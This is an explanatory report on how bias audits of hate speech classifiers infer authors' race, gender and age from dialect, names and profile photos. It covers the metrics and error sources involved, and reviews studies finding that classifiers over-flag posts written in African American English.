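# Inferring author demographics for hate speech bias audits: methods, errors and risks

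## Why do hate speech audits guess who wrote a post?

A hate speech classifier is a program that decides whether a post is hateful, abusive or offensive. Social media platforms use classifiers to screen far more posts than human moderators could read. Platforms may remove a flagged post, hold it for a moderator or block it before it appears. A bias audit tests whether a classifier's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. To test whether a classifier wrongly flags Black authors more often than white ones, an auditor needs to know whether each post really is hateful and what the author's race is. Platforms rarely record an author's race, and outsiders can't see the gender or age data that platforms do hold, so auditors infer the author's group from public information.

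### Unequal treatment without any data on the author

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers build a classifier. They first collect posts, often by searching for slurs and heated topics, because harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter and a random sample would contain few of them. People called annotators then mark each post as toxic or not. Software turns the text into numerical features, and a model learns which features go with the toxic mark. The finished model typically gives each new post a score, and the platform flags every post above a threshold. Newer systems often skip the custom training. Instead, a developer writes instructions for a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, and the model classifies the post.

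A hate speech classifier can treat groups differently without any data on an author's race, gender or age, because people in different communities write differently and the classifier responds to the writing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that such systems respond to vocabulary and surface form rather than to what a message does, so they flag communities whose friendly talk resembles abuse. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English used by many African Americans and some other people. In the research that Sabadin and colleagues review, classifiers labelled AAE offensive up to twice as often as other English.

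Bias can also affect LGBTQ people. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) looked at "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a service that scores toxicity from the text alone. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

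Swearing has a similar effect. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, and found that it wrongly flagged few harmless messages overall. Most of the messages it did wrongly flag came from one dataset, and nearly 73% of those contained profanity. This fits the suspicion that AutoMod treats swear words as a sign of hate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because swearing is common throughout that dataset.

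### Author, target and annotator bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different problems with these classifiers, and each needs its own test.

A classifier has author bias when its errors depend on which group the writer of a post belongs to. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) states that a classifier should not be more likely to remove harmless comments from one group than from another.

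Target bias means that the errors depend on the group a post mentions, whoever wrote it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that an early toxicity model gave an unreasonably high score to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model learned to associate the word with toxicity. An auditor can test for target bias without knowing who wrote a post, by swapping identity words in template sentences and comparing the scores. Dixon and colleagues focused on the text because information about authors is often unavailable.

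Target bias persists in newer models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current LLMs on 421 templates, each filled in for seven groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical. One model had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against 3.6% or less for any other group, but 8 of those 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. Target bias and author bias are hard to separate in such cases, because whether a reclaimed slur is harmless depends largely on who is writing, and templates have no author.

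Annotator bias enters earlier, when people label the training posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that the more racist beliefs annotators held, the less often they saw toxicity in anti-Black posts and the more often they saw it in posts written in AAE. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had members of eight groups, and people outside them, judge 6,822 posts about those groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, though for posts about Asians they more often missed harm that insiders saw. Checking an existing dataset for this problem is often impossible, because more than half of the hate speech datasets in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) came with no information about their annotators.

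The three problems contribute to one another. When annotators read AAE as hostile, their labels train a classifier to flag it, which harms the people who write in it. But only a test for author bias requires an auditor to sort posts by who wrote them, which the auditor has to guess.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose a classifier screens 1,500 posts, 1,000 by authors in group A and 500 by authors in group B. The figures are invented.

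| Author group | True nature of the post | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| A | Hateful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| B | Harmless | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| B | Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags as hate speech. It is 5% for group A (40 of 800 harmless posts) and 15% for group B (60 of 400). The gap is 10 percentage points, and a harmless post from group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one from group A.

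Hateful posts don't enter this calculation. The classifier misses a fifth of them in both groups, so an auditor who looked only at misses would conclude that it treats the groups equally. Looking only at false positives can be just as misleading. A system that performs very poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so its FPR there will be very low. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages and found that when an audit reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly.

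The FPR also depends on which posts the annotators labeled harmless. If they had mistaken 30 of group B's 60 wrongly flagged posts for hate, those 30 would count as correct flags. Group B's FPR would fall to 30 out of 370, or about 8%, and most of the gap would disappear without any change to the classifier. Annotator bias can therefore hide author bias even when the auditor knows who wrote each post.

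Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag fewer posts from everyone, but this doesn't necessarily close the gap between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false positive rate at every possible threshold. The rate is higher for African American English than for standard English at all of them except the extremes, where a classifier flags everything or nothing, so no useful threshold would have closed that model's gap.

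How a gap affects people depends on how the platform uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, people whose comments are wrongly flagged are at a disadvantage. If the site reviews every comment before publishing and starts with the high scores, those same people may see their comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

### One number for several groups

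Auditors often compress the gaps into a single figure, the equality difference. It is the sum, over groups, of the absolute gap between a group's error rate and the overall error rate. For false positives:

equality difference = sum over d of |FPR_d − FPR|

Here d ranges over the groups, FPR_d is the rate for group d, and FPR is the rate for all posts. Dixon and colleagues used the formula for target bias, where d is an identity word such as "gay" or "Muslim". *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) applied it to groups of authors.

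In the table above, the classifier wrongly flags 100 of 1,200 harmless posts, an overall FPR of 8.33%. Group A's FPR is 3.33 points lower, and group B's is 6.67 points higher. These differences add up to 10 points, the gap between the two groups. They always add up to the gap because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two group rates and so must fall between them.

Because the equality difference uses absolute values, however, it doesn't show which group has the higher FPR. If group A had the 15% rate and group B the 5% rate, the overall FPR would move to 11.67%, but the equality difference would still be 10 points. The shortcut of reading the sum as the gap between the two groups' rates can fail if the overall rate includes posts by authors who couldn't be placed in either group. The overall rate may then fall outside the two group rates, which makes the sum larger than the gap.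 Each extra group also adds a term to the sum, so a total over fifty identity words is not comparable with a total over two groups of authors.

The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids the threshold problem. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC measures overall quality reasonably well but can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that scored every comment containing "short" too high, compared with comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each set the AUC was 0.93, because toxic comments still outranked harmless ones, so computing it group by group would not have revealed the bias. With the sets pooled, it dropped to 0.79. One remedy is to rank harmless comments that mention a group against toxic comments that don't, as *Nuanced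 Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) does for target bias.

### Why the true labels are missing

To use any of these measures, an auditor has to know which authors belong to which group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer et al., 2020) reports interviews with 38 people who worked on or around algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Virtually every company that gathered its own data could access gender and age, but few interviewees outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race. European data protection law treats race, but not gender or age, as a special category, and companies tended to stay away from the whole category because of the risk. A product manager at a social media company said people ask "Where's race?" at every assessment.

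Companies were also wary of guessing. One legal specialist explained that users who request a copy of their data might have a right to see what the company has inferred about them, and might not have known that it was inferring anything. Some companies guessed anyway. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* relays an NBC News report on a 2019 internal study of Instagram's automated account removal system. Users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled than those whose activity suggested they were white. Employees said managers told them to stop the research.

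Auditors could ask people directly, but doing that well is slow and expensive. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, Austin (2021) wrote as Meta's civil rights chief that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lacked the data to tell whether people of different races had different experiences on its platforms. Meta planned to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes and to run a voluntary survey.

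Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes how an outside pollster collected the survey answers under random identifiers, encrypted them and split them into fragments, which it distributed among several universities. Meta knew which identifier belonged to which user but never saw an answer. To audit a classifier, it would upload the classifier's outputs in encrypted form and get back only a total for each group, with random noise added. Meta used this process for a survey of one question, which covered only the people who chose to respond. Axios (2025) reported that Austin left the company in January 2025.

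Outside researchers have even less demographic data. None of the platforms covered in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) publish official statistics on the demographics of their American users, let alone labels for individuals. Academic datasets don't make up for this. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes existing datasets for race and ethnicity as small, inaccurate or lacking one of the four largest racial and ethnic groups in the United States.

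Huang and colleagues offer the main defence of guessing under these conditions. They argue that if a classifier performs very differently across inferred groups, it is biased with respect to some difference between the groups, even if that difference doesn't quite match the groups' names. That seems right, but it leaves open how far a measured gap can be from the true one when the labels are wrong.

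### Three labels for one person

"The author's race" can mean different things. For example, a woman might give her race as Latina in a survey, which is her self-identified group. If strangers who see her profile photo take her for white, that is her perceived group. If she took the surname Nguyen when she married, a program that looks up surnames in census tables might return "Asian". That is her inferred label, the group a tool assigns from a post, profile description, name or photo.

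The difference affects what a tool's reported accuracy means. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference, and the reference may itself be a perception. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), four trained annotators produced the "ground truth" for 263 users. They determined race primarily from how people looked in their selfies, with users' own words as supporting evidence. A high score on such a test mostly shows that the tool agrees with observers. The tool could still mislabel the woman in the example and everyone else whom strangers misread.

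### Where the guesses come from

Auditors draw on four sources:

- Posts: a tool estimates the author's group from the wording, for instance by using dialect as a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for group membership.
- Profile descriptions: a tool looks for what people write about themselves, such as pronouns or "Black engineer".
- Names: a tool compares a first name or surname with official records of who bears it.
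- Photos: a face analysis service, a commercial online tool, returns attributes such as gender, age or race for a picture that the auditor submits.

Huang and colleagues deliberately did not use the posts to infer authors' demographics. If the same words determine both the author's inferred group and the classifier's label, a difference between groups may come from those words rather than from who the authors are.

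LLMs have made it easy to combine sources. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave models only an account name or a profile link and asked them to choose the user's gender from "female" and "male" and the user's age from four bands.

Many authors still end up without a label. Coverage is the share of authors a method can label. A tool that labels 300 of 1,000 authors and gets 270 of them right has an accuracy of 90% and a coverage of 30%, but that accuracy may not hold for the other 700. Auditors can often raise accuracy by accepting lower coverage. *Polarization by Default* (2026) used two LLMs to label Twitter users from their profile descriptions and up to 20 recent posts each, and kept a label only when both models gave the same one. That rule reduces wrong labels but leaves more people marked "unknown". About 91% of the authors had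 a description. Without the descriptions, the models could detect minority status for only about 30% of authors, so the researchers restricted the demographic analysis to Twitter and left out Bluesky and Reddit, which offered no equivalent field.

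## What do audits find when they infer race from the posts themselves?

An auditor who has only the text of a post can still try to identify its dialect. The best-known audits of racial bias in hate speech classifiers sort tweets by dialect, treat African American English (AAE) as a proxy for a Black author, and compare how often a classifier flags each group of tweets. Most of them use the same dialect model, whose developers didn't know the race of any tweet's author.

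### From a map to a dialect score

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model from tweets with map coordinates. From a 2013 archive of 16 billion tweets, they took the 90 million they could place in a US census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and authors with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people.

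For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the share of local residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over all of a person's tweets. Someone who sent half their tweets from an area that was 80% Black and half from one that was 20% Black would get a Black share of 50%. Blodgett and colleagues preferred to call the shares a rough proxy for the author and the neighborhood, rather than read this as a 50% chance that the person is Black.

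The model itself consists of four vocabularies, one for each census category. Each vocabulary is a list of how common every word is. The model treats each word in a tweet as a draw from one of the four, so the software has to estimate both the vocabularies and which word came from which. It starts with guesses and revises them one word at a time, over 300 passes through the data. The chance of assigning a word to vocabulary k is proportional to

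(how common the word is in k) × (n_k + 10 × s_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them currently belong to vocabulary k, and s_k is the author's census share for k. The researchers chose the constant 10, which sets how much the neighborhood counts.

In an invented example, someone whose neighborhood is 30% Black and 60% white writes a ten-word tweet, and the software has to assign the tenth word to a vocabulary. Of the other nine words, six currently belong to the Black-aligned vocabulary and three to the white-aligned one. The right-hand factor is (6 + 3)/19 for the Black-aligned vocabulary and (3 + 6)/19 for the white-aligned one. These are equal, so the choice between the two depends on how common the tenth word is in each. If it is 20 times as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary, the software will assign it there about 95% of the time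 (leaving the other two vocabularies out of the calculation). Each pass changes the vocabularies a little, which changes the assignments in the next pass. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood can therefore end up with a low Black-aligned score if its words are typical of other places.

A tweet's score is the estimated share of its language that comes from the Black-aligned vocabulary. Later researchers call this score the probability that the tweet is in AAE. Once trained, the model can score a new tweet from its words, without location data.

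Blodgett and colleagues didn't know the tweeters' race, so they checked the result against linguistic research on AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the Black-aligned vocabulary as elsewhere. "Talmbout", for "talking about", was about 810 times as likely. The habitual "be" of "I be tripping" was 12 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. But such constructions were most common in tweets that scored between 70% and 80% and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. The score also doesn't establish an author's race, because many African Americans don't use AAE.

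### Five datasets, one direction

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets of tweets that people had labeled for abuse. Two of these datasets recur in later work. The Davidson dataset, published in 2017 by the same lead author, consists of tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms. Paid workers marked each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, combines a random sample of tweets with negative-sounding tweets that contain Hatebase terms. Its labels are hateful, abusive, spam and normal. The other three datasets, also named after their creators, are Waseem–Hovy, Waseem and Golbeck.

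The researchers ran the five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people whose language averaged at least 80% Black-aligned and 14.5 million tweets by people whose language averaged at least 80% white-aligned. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that each classifier flagged.

| Training data | Flag | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
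|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only flag that fell more often on white-aligned tweets was the Waseem–Hovy classifier's label for racism, which it almost never used.

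Nobody had labeled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse, so these figures include correct flags as well as wrong ones and are not false positive rates. A gap is evidence of bias only if the two groups' tweets are about equally abusive. Davidson and colleagues argue that racist language should, if anything, be more common in the white-aligned tweets, because white people often aim it at African Americans. This argument is reasonable for hate speech but weaker for the "offensive" label, which people may apply to any swearing.

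Another experiment compared only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. It appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most gaps between the two groups narrowed and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labeled nearly all the rest offensive in both groups, so the word alone was almost enough to get a tweet flagged. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the gap grew for the Founta classifier, which labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones hateful.

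### Wrong flags and the people behind the labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) calculated error rates in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by testing classifiers on tweets that annotators had already labeled. They trained one neural network on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, and used the dialect model to sort the test tweets.

The Davidson classifier put a false "offensive" label on 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier put a false "abusive" label on 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets. Of the tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, it gave none of these labels to 30.5% of the white-aligned ones and 4.2% of the AAE ones. These rates aren't quite the FPR defined earlier because each is for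 a single label. For example, a tweet that annotators had marked as hate speech counts as "not offensive".

The 46.3% figure is unreliable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test data as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. When they retrained the same kind of network, the rate was 38.3%. The Founta figure is more reliable because annotators marked only 71% of the AAE tweets in that dataset as toxic. Xia and colleagues add that if annotators overestimate the toxicity of AAE, the real rates may be higher.

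Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators overestimate how offensive tweets in African American English (AAE) are. They asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw the dialect predicted by the dialect model, and a third was told whether the author was likely to be Black or white, based on the same model. When workers saw an AAE tweet alone, 42.5% of answers were that it could offend someone, compared with 33.1% when they also saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were told the likely race. The share who were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they were told the likely race, but did not change significantly when they were shown the dialect instead.

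The experiment shows that annotators' judgments depend on who they think is writing, but it is weaker evidence that the lower figures are correct. Primed workers read in the instructions that certain words are harmless in AAE, so some may simply have been complying, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have wanted not to seem prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

The results also depend on how researchers collect the tweets. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) report that only 2.8% of AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset were labeled neutral, compared with 51.8% of tweets in standard English. A search for slurs and insults finds the AAE tweets that contain them and leaves out ordinary ones. The pattern partly reverses in the HateXplain dataset, which includes posts from Gab, a platform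 known for hosting far-right groups. Annotators marked 35.0% of the standard English posts in HateXplain as hateful, compared with 15.3% of the AAE posts.

### What happens with self-reported race

All the group labels so far are guesses from wording, but for *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) asked people their race. They distrusted census-based labels because the figures go out of date, people tweet away from home, and those who share their location aren't typical Twitter users. They recruited Americans through online surveys and paid each participant $3. Participants gave their race, gender, age, education and income, and the name of a Twitter account with more than 100 tweets. After paying them, the researchers asked whether the account was theirs. They removed 22 people who said it wasn't, as well as 10 celebrity accounts.

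The dataset contained 5.4 million tweets from about 4,100 people, with up to 3,200 tweets per person. About 3,180 of the people were white, partly because one of the surveys admitted only white participants. 374 were African American, 241 Latino and 140 Asian. The analysis left out 153 multiracial participants and 40 who chose "other".

Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on these tweets and on the tweets the dialect model had sorted. The table gives the average probability each classifier assigned to a label.

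| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The Davidson classifier's gap is 20.2 points when measured by dialect and 6.5 points when measured by self-reported race. Both gaps run in the same direction, which is the best evidence in these early audits that the bias affects Black authors and isn't just a product of the dialect labels. But using the dialect gap to estimate the racial gap would have overstated it by a factor of about three.

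Much of the difference probably comes from which tweets each comparison includes. The dialect comparison includes only tweets that scored above 80%, the most distinctively worded, while the survey comparison includes everything a participant posted, and most people don't write in AAE all the time. A tweet's AAE score correlates only weakly (0.21) with whether its author identified as African American. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of African American participants' tweets scored like the AAE tweets in the table and the rest scored like white participants' tweets, the average would be 19.8%, almost exactly the observed figure.

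That can't be the whole explanation, because the collections differ in other ways. One holds conversational tweets from 2013 that carried a location, and the other recent tweets of every kind by people who answered paid surveys. The white figure also drops between them, from 18.5% to 13.5%, which has nothing to do with AAE. Neither collection has labels for abuse, so both comparisons again assume that the groups are equally toxic on average.

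A better classifier didn't remove the racial gap. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a larger and more accurate model on the Founta data and ran it on 12,000 tweets from the survey. It flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. They then tested several ways to reduce the bias. Of those that left the labels unchanged, training only on tweets that were hard for the model to learn helped AAE most. It cut the FPR on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 13.7%, but the gap between Black and white authors was still 5.3 points, which an audit that measured only dialect would have missed.

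Correcting labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labeled AAE tweets in white-aligned English, then changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier found nothing toxic in the rewrite. This changed the labels of 954 tweets and narrowed the gap between authors to 3.7 points. They warned against using the method in practice because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE and can produce toxic text.

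### How well writing predicts race

The survey also lets researchers test text-based guesses against how people identify themselves. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained models to identify the members of each group and measured them by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member.

| Method | African American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
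| Words, trained on the survey | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| Words, trained on perceived race | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| Tweet scores from Blodgett and colleagues, averaged per person | 0.802 | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.718 |

The last row comes from a model trained to reproduce the dialect scores. It does fairly well for African Americans and poorly for Asians. The poor result for Asians is consistent with the dialect model's makers' own observation that its "Asian" vocabulary was mostly foreign words. Adding surname information improved the results for all four groups.

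An AUC of 0.866 can make the survey-trained model seem better at labeling individuals than it is. When it had to assign each person to one of four groups, it was right 83.7% of the time, but labeling everyone white would have been right 80.8% of the time. With the groups balanced, its accuracy was 55.5%, against 25% for guessing. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar concluded that such models may be useful for totals but not for judging individuals. They also had at least 100 tweets per person, far more than an auditor who has only a single post.

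These models can use what people write about, such as the sports they follow, as well as their dialect. That helps prediction, but it adds another source of error, because an auditor may mistake an effect of the topic for an effect of the author's race.

### The same words on both sides

Huang and colleagues avoided using posts to label their authors because the same words can determine both the group label and whether the post is flagged.

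Sap and colleagues give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", in which "his ass" is AAE for "him". Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored that sentence at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. If a Black woman posted both, the dialect model might well count the first as AAE, but nothing in the second suggests a Black author, so it would be left out of the AAE group or even counted as white-aligned. The AAE group would then fill up with the posts by Black authors that classifiers tend to flag, and the measured gap could be much larger than the gap between Black and white authors.

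Davidson and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. They noted that the n-word ending in "-a" was fifteen times as frequent in the Black-aligned tweets, and that words tied to abuse in the training data might also be ones the dialect model uses to predict race. They compared tweets that share one keyword, which controls for that keyword but not for the others.

In a later study, Sap and colleagues took each word in turn and left out the tweets containing it. Almost all the correlations between AAE and toxic labels remained, so no single word explains them. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a".

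In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share that a Davidson-trained classifier labelled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that a Founta-trained classifier labelled hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. Word choice therefore matters a great deal, while four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be", made little difference. In a check of 50 edited tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, so leftover swearing may explain some of the 64.1% still labelled offensive.

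Reclaimed slurs may be a bigger problem than swearing in general. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four models correctly classified almost all harmless profanity but only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. Those slurs are also among the words most likely to mark a post as AAE.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools while statistically controlling for grammar, word categories and overall meaning. Most of the tools were still biased against AAE expressions in most settings. This makes it hard to attribute the effect entirely to Black-aligned tweets being ruder or covering different topics.

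One can also accept the objection but deny that it matters much. If a classifier flags harmless posts because they are in AAE, it harms the people who write that way, whatever their race. Zhou and colleagues write that treating AAE as a more toxic or less proper English is linguistic discrimination that upholds racial hierarchies. *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey of research on bias in language software, similarly criticizes work that treats AAE as just another nonstandard variety without considering its place in society.

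This reply is correct, but it changes the question. A dialect audit can show that a classifier penalizes AAE, but not how much more often Black people lose posts than white people do, and it leaves out Black authors who don't write in AAE. It also has to establish that the flagged posts are harmless, which is hard when it compares different posts by different people.

### Tests on current models

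Some newer tests avoid that difficulty by writing the same content in different dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this for filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts, roughly half of them harmful, in five varieties of English. Each version kept the harmful or harmless label of its original, so the test didn't depend on an author's race or an annotator's reaction to dialect.

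The filters made different kinds of errors. An open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but a smaller share in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false positives in standard English, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English and 3.1 percentage points fewer in AAE.

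Unfamiliar spelling could have explained such results. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had shifted as much as it did with dialect. They found that the filters reacted specifically to dialect features. The main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect. Translating the prompts back into standard English showed that they had kept their meaning, but not that anyone would write them that way. In one sample prompt, "rumpled sheets" became "them wrinkled sheets", while "35mm lens, f/2.0" stayed the same.

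Retraining the open-source filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the penalty. Maronikolakis and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with the Davidson dataset, but their classifier still classified about 95% of AAE tweets as offensive. The labels probably explain the difference, because equal numbers don't help if nearly every AAE example in the training data is marked as offensive.

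General-purpose language models show the bias too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 16 rating tasks, and 18 of them rated AAE speakers as more toxic than speakers of standard English, by a modest 0.091 on average. Across all 16 tasks, 121 of 304 comparisons were statistically significant. Developers who use such models to label training data could pass the bias on to the classifiers they train, as human annotators did.

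The errors also match an old stereotype of Black people as angry. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion-detection models falsely detected anger and disgust more often in tweets dense with AAE. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed joy in those tweets at least 3.5 times as often as in other tweets.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five widely used commercial moderation services. All five flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much content related to Black people, often because they relied on words such as "black". This is target bias rather than author bias, but Black authors are presumably among the most likely to write such posts.

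## What did the audit that labelled authors from their profile photos find?

Huang and colleagues grouped authors using their profiles, whereas the dialect audits used their posts. They had a face analysis service guess each author's age, race and gender from the profile photo, then trained four hate speech classifiers and compared the groups' error rates. In English, the false positive rates (FPRs) for authors labelled white and non-white differed by about 6 percentage points for two of the classifiers. The published figures don't show which group had the higher rate, though there are some hints in the data that it was the white group.

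### Seven datasets and one face service

Huang and colleagues asked for 16 published datasets of tweets and obtained seven. The three English ones were the Founta, Waseem–Hovy and Waseem datasets, which Davidson and colleagues had also used. The seven datasets had different labels, so Huang and colleagues reduced the labels to hateful or not hateful.

| Language | Authors | Tweets | Tweets per author | Marked hateful | Authors labelled white |
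|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 1.3 | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 1.5 | 19.5% | 98.1% |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 127 | 8.9% | 89.5% |
| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 3.1 | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 1.1 | 39.7% | 54.9% |

The researchers sent the profile photos to Face++, a service run by the Chinese company Megvii. They chose it because in earlier comparisons it had been the most accurate service on Twitter photos and relatively good on darker skin. If a photo contained several faces, they kept the first result. They dropped anyone who appeared to be under 13.

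For the audit, Huang and colleagues reduced each label to two values. Gender was male or female. They split age at the median, which ranged from 26 in the Portuguese data to 43 in the Italian, so "older" means something different in each language. Race was white or non-white. They give several reasons for this: race is hard to infer accurately, coarse labels contain fewer errors, and two groups of similar size are easier to compare. But an audit that groups all non-white authors together can't show how a classifier treats Black authors in particular.

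It is unclear where the audit's Latino label came from. Huang and colleagues write that they mapped the outputs of Face++ into Asian, Black, Latino and white. But Jung and colleagues, whose 2018 comparison of face services they cite for the accuracy of Face++, list only white, Black and Asian as its outputs. Regrouping three categories can't produce a fourth, so either Face++ had added an output or the Latino labels came from somewhere else. If Face++ had no Latino category, it would have labelled Latino authors white, Black or Asian, and the audit would have counted many of them as white. That could matter a lot in the Spanish data, where about two-thirds of the authors with a known location were outside Spain.

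The researchers took each author's country from the profile's location field. They kept locations that were map coordinates or well-formed place names, looked them up with Google Maps, and recorded whether the author was in the dataset's main country, such as the United States for English.

Many authors had no usable photo or location. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) reused the English data in *HateDebias* and found that only 23,276 of 59,179 training tweets (39%) had labels for race, gender, age and country, so studying all four together means losing most of the corpus.

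### What the accuracy check measured

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 50 authors in each language from those Face++ had labelled. Three crowd workers, who first had to pass five test questions, judged each photo. They chose between the same two values for each attribute that the audit used, and the majority answer became the reference.

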